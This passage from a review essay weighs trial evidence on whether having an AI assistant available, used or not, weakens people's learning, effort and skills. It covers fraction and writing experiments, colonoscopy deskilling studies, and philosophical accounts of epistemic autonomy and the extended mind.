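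Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people did twelve fraction problems of growing difficulty with an assistant and three more without it. The assistant, GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". A randomly chosen control group did all fifteen problems alone. People could skip any problem. Since there was no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

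The second experiment repeated the first with some changes. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with the assistant and three without. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had the assistant.

| Experiment | Solved, never had the assistant | Solved, had it earlier | Skipped, never had the assistant | Skipped, had it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
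| 2, fractions | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3, reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

People who had lost the assistant solved fewer problems in every experiment (d = 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42). They also skipped more problems, but this difference was not significant in the second and largest experiment (p = 0.24), so the evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems.

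The first experiment also has a serious flaw. To ensure that everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members than the control group did.

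If the researchers had excluded the same share of both groups, the AI group would have lost about 44 more people. In the worst case, none of those 44 solved any of the final problems, so the rest of the AI group would have averaged 75 per cent and the gap would disappear.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by starting everyone on three easy problems without help and basing the exclusions on those, which removed about 12 per cent of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the assistant did, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank from 17 to 6 percentage points but remained significant.

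Even that gap may not be due entirely to the assistant. The second experiment's instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Someone who has worked through eleven problems on paper will probably do the last three that way too. The AI group was also told that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones, so its removal was not a complete surprise.

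### The people who never asked

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 37 (12 per cent) said they had not used it. According to the chat logs, 31 of those 37 had sent no messages.

| | People | Solved at the end | Change from the opening problems (percentage points) | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
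| Mainly took answers | 189 | 65% | −11 | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 | 5% |
| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 89% | +11 | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 | 7% |

The AI group's overall score is the average of its three parts, weighted by their size:

(189 × 65 + 82 × 76 + 37 × 89) / 308 = 71 per cent

The AI group scored 6 points below the control group overall, but the people in it who did not use the assistant scored 12 points above the control group. They also skipped no more problems than the control group did. There is no visible sign here that having an assistant available makes people careless or quick to give up.

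But these 37 people chose not to use the assistant, and they may have been unusually good at fractions or unusually determined. Liu and colleagues conclude that the groups started with similar skill and motivation because they did not differ significantly on the opening problems, but this evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Three one-step problems can't distinguish well between people who are competent and people who are very good, and they show little about who will persist with a three-step problem. With only 37 non-users, a real difference could also easily fail to reach significance.

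Nobody can identify the people in the control group who would not have used the assistant if they had been given it. If those people scored 95 per cent, having the assistant available lowered the non-users' score by 6 points, to 89 per cent, but if they scored 80 per cent, it raised the non-users' score by 9.

The non-users averaged 89 per cent, so having the assistant available could have lowered their average by at most 11 points. They made up 12 per cent of the AI group, so this could account for at most 1.3 points of the 6-point gap, or a little over 2 if the true average for such people is nearer 81 per cent, which the small sample allows. Most of the gap must therefore come from people who used the assistant, though some of them may also have tried less before they first asked it anything.

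A later trial had many more non-users. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave 704 people ten fraction problems to practise on, followed by six to solve alone. In the group with an ordinary assistant, 43 of the 137 people never used it. The group as a whole solved 62 per cent of the final problems, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised without AI. The published averages imply a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the assistant may have made no difference, or as much difference as in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues. If the users lost nothing, the 3-point gap could reflect a loss of nearly 10 points among the non-users.

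In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 adults on puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, 82 of them could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI show them where one object belonged. The paper combines the people who had the AI but never asked for help with those who never had it, but the published averages allow a rough estimate for the first group. From the first phase to the last, people without the AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute. The combined group of 75 improved by 1.83, which implies about 1.7 for the 33 who had the AI and never asked. The margin of error is about 1 object per minute, so the difference between 1.95 and 1.7 could easily be due to chance.

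### Trials in which access helped

All 334 students in the economics trial by Fischer and colleagues took the final test unaided. Those who had studied with the AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who had only the text. The gain was 0.34 for students who had the tutor from the start and 0.13, which was not statistically significant, for those who had to wait ten minutes for it. The researchers had expected the students who waited to do better, because they would read alone first. However, the difference between the two tutor groups is uncertain (p = 0.066).

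The paper's title says that the tutor did not crowd out reading effort, but the researchers did not measure how much students read after their first message to it. The trial also has very few non-users. The analyses of students' messages include only 212 of the 222 students with the tutor, so about ten seem never to have written anything.

The students who had to wait ten minutes for the tutor then had it for fifteen and sent about seven messages each, yet they did not clearly outperform students who never had it. Perhaps they read less carefully while waiting because they knew that help was coming, and the tutor only made up for that. Fischer and colleagues suggest instead that students accumulated questions while they waited and then asked them in a burst, which disrupted their learning. The trial's results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

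In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 undergraduates, access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points from the control group's 56.3 per cent, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. On an unannounced test a week later, the gain was 5.1 points, which was also 0.27 standard deviations because scores on that test varied less.

Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but spent about 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching. Some of the gain on the first test may be due to cheating, because students who had been allowed AI broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the gain.

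The paper does not report separate scores for the third of students who had ChatGPT open and never used it, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. On the first test, students who used it mainly for explanations scored 0.44 standard deviations above the control group, and those who let it do the work scored 0.33 above. If the remaining users did about as well as these two groups, the non-users must have scored about the same as the control group. The same calculation for the test a week later puts the non-users about 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the control group. With roughly 35 non-users, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the results give no evidence of harm and only very weak evidence of a benefit.

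The largest trials in this group concern writing. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people took a short lesson on clear writing and were then randomly assigned to practise on a cover letter with an AI tool, practise without it, or not practise. The tool immediately rewrote their text using the lesson's principles. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a different letter without AI.

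People who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much during practice as people who had practised alone, but they wrote better letters afterwards (d = 0.38). The advantage was just as large the next day. An AI model scored the letters on how well they followed the principles, which might favour people who had seen an AI apply them. Human readers who did not know how each person had practised also preferred the letters from people who had used the tool, but by a smaller margin, picking them in 54 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for letters from people who had practised alone.

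In a further experiment with 2,003 people, some participants only saw a letter that the AI had rewritten and could not use the tool or edit the letter. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool. So reading a good example was enough to produce the gain, and having the tool available added nothing that the experiment could detect.

### Trials in which access did harm

The best-known evidence of harm is a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. According to Fan, students who could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. Contractor and Reyes put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations.

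Other students in the same trial had a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better on the practice problems, with no clear loss in the exam. Both groups had an assistant available throughout, so having one can't by itself explain why they differed. Expectations could still explain part of the difference, since a student who knows she can get the full solution has less reason to think first than one who knows she will only get a hint.

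In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a larger loss among software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Fan reports that those with an AI assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz (d = 0.74) and did not finish significantly faster. In screen recordings, the loss was associated with handing work over to the AI, while engineers who used it more actively seemed to learn about as much as those without it. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain this pattern.

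Two other papers report little or no effect on what people could do afterwards. In the two laboratory experiments in *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), access to a chatbot made no significant difference to how much students learned about programming overall. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnosed a business problem and wrote a reply to their boss. People with an assistant wrote much better replies. When they later answered questions about the problem without it, they did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better.

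### Why the results differ

| Trial | What people did with the assistant | Test without it | Difference from people without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Coded with an unfamiliar library | Quiz on the library | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions, or answered reading questions | More of the same | −0.45, −0.20, −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practised mathematics | Mathematics exam | −0.19 |
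| Maier and colleagues | Solved fractions | New fractions | −0.09 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Learned to program | Test of what they had learned | Not significant |
| Cruces and colleagues | Solved a business problem | Questions about the same problem | +0.17 for less educated people |
| Fischer and colleagues | Read a textbook | Questions on the text | +0.23 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read and wrote an essay | Questions on the subject | +0.27 |
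| Lira and colleagues | Rewrote a cover letter | Rewriting another letter | +0.38 |

The task explains much of this. People learn to solve fraction problems mainly by solving them, and an assistant that supplies the answer takes away the practice. A student who reads about economics or gene editing has to understand a text, and an explanation can help her understand more of it. The cover letters don't fit this division, because people practised the same skill they were tested on. Lira and colleagues suggest that a finished letter shows how to apply the principles of good writing, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how to reach it.

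Incentives may matter too. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same and told them so, which gave people little reason to practise when the assistant could answer in two seconds. Fischer and colleagues rewarded correct answers on the test without AI, as did Contractor and Reyes, and Cruces and colleagues paid partly for the follow-up questions. None of these three trials found a loss, but they also used different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of money from that of the task. An experiment could do so by giving everyone fraction problems and an assistant, and paying a random half for the problems they solve after the assistant is removed.

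People might also work harder if they know that a test without AI is coming. Maier and colleagues told people about the test before they started practising. About 31 per cent then did not use the assistant, compared with 12 per cent in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, and the loss was smaller, as the study-effort rule predicts. However, the assistant in Maier and colleagues' trial also gave full answers only when people explicitly asked for them, which may have had the same effect.

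Surprise tests do not always show a loss. The gain persisted in Contractor and Reyes's second test, which was unannounced. But in a smaller trial that Fan describes, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

Most trials also find that people who ask for explanations or hints do better afterwards than people who ask for answers. Lehmann and colleagues found that students who let the chatbot solve exercises covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood more. Here too, people chose how to use the AI.

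Maier and colleagues provide better evidence because they randomly assigned some people to receive feedback on how they used the assistant. After each practice problem, these people saw a short description of how much work they had left to the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about half. The share of people who used the assistant was similar with feedback (67 per cent) and without it (69 per cent), so the feedback seems to have changed how people used the assistant more than whether they did. It also told them to pay attention to their own understanding, which may have helped them solve the final problem regardless of how they used the assistant.

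The same trial also tested a reward for using less help. Some people earned ten points for solving a problem with no help or only general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth any money. Fewer people in this group used the assistant at all (61 per cent), but the group solved only 58 per cent of the final problems, and there was no evidence that the reward affected learning.

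### Effort before the first question

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time people spent on each puzzle before requesting a hint. People who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of hints was unrelated to their improvement. An extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent better accuracy at the end and 2.5 per cent faster solutions.

This is a correlation between two behaviors, and the researchers say it may not be causal. The measure also can't show how hard people were working before they asked, and neither can the reading times before the first message to the AI tutor.

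Trials that delay access can give better evidence about cause and effect, but their results differ on whether the delay helps. In the trial by Fischer and colleagues, students whose access was delayed did worse than those who had the tutor throughout. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which people with enough time thought more critically if they began a task alone and got AI help later. Those with early access tended to fix on the information and positions they had found through the AI. Time may explain part of the difference between the results, since ten minutes alone is a large part of a 25-minute session.

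Availability may also affect effort in a way that none of these trials could detect. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), engineering students taking introductory programming describe how just knowing about AI affected their motivation. Some wondered whether programming skills would still be valuable, and some felt that their effort counted for less when classmates could get similar results with less work. Their accounts can't show whether they worked less. But if knowing that classmates and future employers have AI discourages students, it would do so in both groups of a trial, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

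## What long availability does to skills and habits

Most experiments with AI assistants last less than an hour, while many people will have an assistant within reach for decades. Whether small effects add up depends on the kind of effect. In the word-list experiments, people who learned they would lose their list immediately studied harder. An effect like that could recur every day for years without growing. Other effects can accumulate. If a student skims a chapter on gene editing and the next chapter assumes she understood it, she falls further behind.

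Having an AI tool available for a long time could reduce skill in three ways. People may practise a skill less and let it fade, they may never learn it, or they may get into the habit of asking the tool, which leaves fewer occasions to practise.

Short trials provide little evidence about long-term changes in skills and habits. Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, went further than most by giving 30 adults eight sessions of puzzles, reading and trivia over four weeks. Half of the participants used ChatGPT. They did several tasks faster or more accurately, but the two groups' scores on standard intelligence tests changed by similar amounts. With 15 people per group and no more than eight hours of exposure, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

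### Doctors who had AI on some days

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

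The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, with a margin of error that puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The "after" rates for each clinic in this table are calculated from the published totals.

| Clinic | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
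| All | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The two clinics that started highest had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without clinic 3, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant, but clinic 3 had the largest fall, so leaving it out is bound to shrink the estimate.

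The study was observational, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients examined without AI were slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. Adjusting for age group and sex hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

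The results on AI days are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Their vigilance may have dropped by more than the system could make up for, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate on both kinds of day. A comparison with clinics that went through the same suspension without AI could have separated these explanations, but the study included no such clinics.

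The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites critics who object that this fall was not significant, but the similar size of the two drops weakens their objection. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so any extra misses were probably of less serious growths.

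If the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because these doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly as many examinations without AI as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less while the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when the AI is off.

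In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors with a reliable detector may focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This would be sensible with the AI on but risky with it off, so they recommend regular practice without it. The study has no data on where the doctors focused their attention. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

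Even if the effect is real, it would not be evidence of what an unused tool does, because the doctors could not use the AI on the days in question and had been using it on other days.

### Follow-ups in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

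| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23 per cent, so the study only just rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, which may mean they paid it little attention and had not come to rely on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

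Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues describe putting AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years, so that doctors worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high rates improved, though they might have done so over three years anyway. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much in period, population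 and method to allow definite conclusions.

So the Polish result is a warning from one study, and two later studies with more examinations did not find the same loss.

### Skills that people never learn

Some researchers use the term "never-skilling" for failing to learn a skill because a tool does the work from the start. It is harder to detect than the fading of a skill someone already has. Researchers can compare an experienced doctor's performance with that doctor's earlier record, but they can only compare a trainee who has always had AI with other trainees.

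In the trials, students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT then did worse in the exam, which is evidence of never-skilling on a small scale. Maier and colleagues cite data from a large learning platform on which students retained less as they shifted work to AI. Those data are observational, so the pattern may arise because students hand over the work they care least about. They also cite a meta-analysis of programming studies that found AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning.

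In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees who look for the AI's marks will never learn to search for themselves. The one direct comparison of such trainees, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), suggests otherwise. It compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of examinations, and the others in 30.3 per cent. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect more thoroughly. Those doctors took about a minute longer per examination, which fits that explanation, but the times were missing for 38 per cent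 of examinations.

This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it seem, because there were only six doctors and they were not randomly assigned to their training. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outscored the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Still, the study shows that training with AI need not stop people from learning to work without it. A mark on the screen draws a trainee's attention to something she can then examine, whereas a finished answer to a fraction problem can let a student skip the work entirely.

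Never-skilling can also happen without any consultation. Someone who decides not to learn French because her phone can translate it gives up a skill even if she never opens the translation app. The engineering students who wondered whether programming would still be worth learning were weighing this kind of choice. Not learning may be reasonable, and the model of costly self-control also allows for cases where a patient person does better without the skill. But a laboratory experiment can't detect the choice, because people decide what to learn long before they sign up.

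### How asking becomes a habit

The third route begins with small decisions about easy tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

In the first study, one group said whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and another group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page. The first group chose AI for 33 per cent of the tasks, and the second used it for 47 per cent. On the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the first group was asked for preferences rather than predictions, and the second group was made up of different people. The chatbot was also just below the answer box, where it may have been more tempting than people imagined.

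In the second study, people expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. Those randomly assigned to use it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant, and on the easier versions they took 10 seconds longer than people working alone. Writing the request took more than half of the time. People judged fairly well how long they would take alone, but they overestimated how fast the AI would be.

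The third study tested whether using AI leads people to use it more. It randomly assigned 592 people to first do two easy tasks with AI, two harder tasks with AI, two easy tasks alone, two harder tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. People who had started with AI used it for 44.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

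People who had worked without AI later used it about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire. This suggests that using AI early on raised later use, rather than unaided work lowering it.

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which using AI leads to more use and to more mistaken beliefs about it. Their numbers don't imply that use would keep rising. Suppose that people always used AI for 44.5 per cent of the tasks that followed a task done with AI, and for 27.7 per cent of those that followed a task done alone. Their long-run share of use, p, would then satisfy

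p = 0.445p + 0.277(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.33. Use would settle at a third of tasks, only a little above the 27.7 per cent. For a habit to grow over the years, the carry-over from one task to the next would have to become stronger with repetition, and a study of four tasks in one sitting can't show whether it does. The result may not reflect habit at all. People whom an experimenter has just told to use a chatbot may think they are supposed to continue, or may just carry on with what they were doing.

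The behaviour can also be a reasonable choice to save effort. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which AI again saved no time overall, but people using it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone may be happy to take a few extra seconds to avoid a dull sum. That would help explain why the habit persists, since the relief is immediate and the lost practice is hard to notice.

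The third study varied whether people had used AI, so it can't show that having it available is enough to start a habit. Availability matters here mainly because it gives people opportunities to use AI. A student who at first asks a chatbot about only the hardest paragraphs may later ask about easy ones too, and so get less practice reading on her own.

### Satellite navigation, calculators and autopilots

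Older tools have been in use long enough for researchers to study their effects over years. In a 2020 study that Margondai and colleagues summarise, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and that heavier users' spatial memory declined more steeply over three years. The follow-up sample was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to use navigation, so people whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have relied on it more.

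Calculators have a better record. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 classroom studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington combined 54 in 2003. Neither analysis found a general loss of skill, and calculator use tended to improve pupils' calculation and problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But people whose memory is failing may stop using technology, so this doesn't show that technology protects the mind.

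The calculator is a reassuring precedent for an assistant that takes over one step of a task. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, and can spend the time saved on long division on the problem itself. A chatbot can choose the method and write up the answer as well as do the sum. It can also help with many kinds of task, so someone who uses it to save time on one skill may hand over the next one too. A calculator is almost never wrong, but a person who relies on a chatbot needs some skill of her own to notice its mistakes.

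Satellite navigation is more like AI agents that draft replies or finish tasks unprompted than like an ordinary chatbot. A driver who has entered a destination hears every turn without asking, so she seldom tries to work out the route. A chatbot waits for a question, which gives its user a chance to think first, but agents remove that chance. Navigation is only a single skill, though, and a loss of spatial memory is weak evidence of what happens to writing or reasoning.

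Autopilots also act without being asked, but sources disagree about how they affect pilots' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which pilots kept most of their manual skill but got worse at keeping track of the situation and diagnosing failures. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite a study in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. If the first pattern applied to AI, people would keep the routine parts of a skill and lose the judgment they need when the tool fails.

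### The comparison nobody has made

All of this evidence concerns people who used a tool or worked alongside one. No study has yet followed people who had AI available for years but rarely used it, and compared them with similar people who did not have it. The Polish clinics could not provide that comparison because the system came on automatically. Clinics that let doctors decide whether to use the AI would be better suited to this comparison. Orzeszko and colleagues mention a study of such a setting, in which doctors switched the AI on in only 52 per cent of examinations. But comparing the examinations with and without it would not be enough, since doctors may switch it on for the patients they find difficult.

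A better study would randomly choose which workplaces get the AI tool years before others, and test everyone's unaided skill each year. It would focus on tasks that employees rarely use the tool for, according to usage logs, because any effect of access on those skills would come almost entirely from people who don't use it for them. Suppose that 5 of every 100 employees use the tool for such a task and gain 10 points on the yearly test, which raises the average by 0.5 points. If the average still falls by 3 points, the other 95 must have lost about 3.7 points on average.

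Keeping a comparison group without AI for that long would be difficult. Employees without an assistant at work may have one on their phones, and they know their employer may introduce one later.

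## What the findings mean for epistemic autonomy

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to control how they form, check and revise their own beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, so the findings on memory and effort look worrying on one account and mostly harmless on another.

One account equates autonomy with self-reliance, which means working things out for yourself and believing things for reasons you understand. A student who can explain from memory how Cas9 finds the right place to cut is more self-reliant than one who has to ask a chatbot. People who memorise less because they expect to have a list give up a little self-reliance, even if the list is there when they need it.

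The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody can live up to this ideal. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and some would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If each physicist believed only what he or she had personally checked, none could believe the paper's conclusion. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to someone who knows better than to think for oneself.

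On the other account, autonomy is self-government, which means deciding well whom to trust, about what, and when to stop. A patient who can't read her own scan governs her beliefs well if she chooses a competent doctor and gets a second opinion when the advice seems odd. J. Adam Carter's *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) argues that people need a kind of autonomy to know anything at all. Carter considers extreme cases, such as a brain implant that feeds its owner true beliefs, and argues that these beliefs fall short of knowledge if they arise in a way that bypasses the person's own abilities. A student who uses her judgment in deciding to believe a chatbot's answer has not bypassed her own abilities.

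Memorising less therefore reduces self-reliance but not necessarily self-government. The student may have decided sensibly where to keep her definitions. Memorising less becomes a problem for self-government if she no longer knows enough to recognise a bad answer, or doesn't realise how little she remembers.

### Could an assistant be part of someone's mind?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned the line between a person's own memory and her tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and has written the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. If this argument also applied to chatbots, a student who memorised less because she had one might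 have lost nothing of her own.

Clark and Chalmers gave three main conditions: Otto has the notebook with him constantly and routinely uses it, he can easily get the information out, and he trusts it automatically. They were less sure about a fourth, that the information is in the notebook because Otto consciously accepted it in the past.

An assistant on a phone is almost always available, although a company can suspend an account or withdraw a model, and a school can ban assistants from exams. Getting information from it is easy for anyone who knows what to ask. Many people also seem to trust AI almost automatically, since participants in the film study mostly accepted its wrong answers. But the condition of automatic trust describes how people treat their memory, not whether a source deserves their trust. A person who automatically trusts an unreliable assistant meets this condition better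 than a careful user does, even though she manages her reliance on it less well.

The assistant clearly fails the fourth condition, because it writes a new answer each time, which the student has never seen, let alone accepted. Without a condition like this, we would have to say, absurdly, that she already believes everything a chatbot could tell her about subjects she has never heard of.

The company behind an assistant can also change its answers overnight. This alone does not stop the assistant from counting as part of a user's mind, because human memories also change, often unnoticed. But nobody else decides how Inga's memories change, whereas a company may change an assistant's answers for its own reasons, as if a publisher could rewrite the addresses in Otto's notebook while he slept. The part of an assistant most like the notebook is its saved record of what a user has told it, provided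 that she can read and correct it. Its general answers are more like an expert's testimony, so she still has to decide when to trust them. Even if the assistant did count as part of her mind, the worry about autonomy would remain, because the company could then change part of her mind.

### The case for concern

The argument that AI threatens self-government has two premises:

1. To govern her reliance on a source, a person must know roughly what she knows herself, be able to check the source, and be willing to withhold judgment.
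2. Having an AI assistant weakens at least one of these abilities.

It follows that an assistant can reduce the autonomy even of someone who is happy to depend on others.

The requirement to check a source has to mean judging how reliable it is rather than following all its reasoning, since Hardwig's physicists couldn't do that. Judging reliability still takes some knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong. A student who has studied the subject notices five of the mistakes, and one who has skimmed it notices one. If they judge the assistant by the mistakes they notice, the first will think it is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent, so the student who needs to be more careful will see less reason to be.

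The evidence for the second premise looks different depending on whether people merely had a tool or also used it.

| Ability | Evidence about availability | Evidence about use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what one knows | People who had expected a word list overestimated their unaided recall by 16 percentage points | People who searched the web rated their memory higher, and people who used ChatGPT overestimated their joint score |
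| Checking a source | People who expected a list recalled fewer real words and more words that had not been on it | Practising with an assistant lowered later scores in some trials and raised them in others |
| Withholding judgment | People said "don't know" slightly more often with internet access, though a replication found the reverse | People seldom said "don't know" once an AI had given them an answer |

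None of the table's evidence about availability comes from studies of AI. The best of it concerns self-knowledge. The evidence about checking is indirect, since nobody asked the participants to find mistakes in the list. Availability may even help people withhold judgment, because someone who says "let me check" has not yet committed to an answer. The case against having an unused assistant available is therefore much weaker than the case against consulting one uncritically.

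Offloading is often rational when people judge their tools correctly. If a list will almost certainly be available, memorising it is a waste of effort. But people often misjudge their tools. In the study of easy tasks, for example, they greatly overestimated how much time AI would save them.

Another reply is that people can spend the effort they save on harder work. The experiments on saved files show that this is possible, since people learned a second list better after saving the first. Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which software developers with an AI tool shifted from managing projects towards writing code, and a large field experiment in which office workers saved time with no detectable change in their mix of tasks.

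People have always shared knowledge, as defenders of AI can also point out. Anna can forget about the car because her partner Tom remembers it. But this only works if one of them knows about the car, and if both rely on a chatbot, neither does. Each may be making a sensible choice, so whether this matters depends on how it affects the group.

### When everybody learns a little less

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which sensible individual choices destroy shared knowledge. Good decisions in the model require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people work hard on their own cases, they also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution on a public forum. Almost all the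 benefit of the post goes to other people, so she doesn't consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

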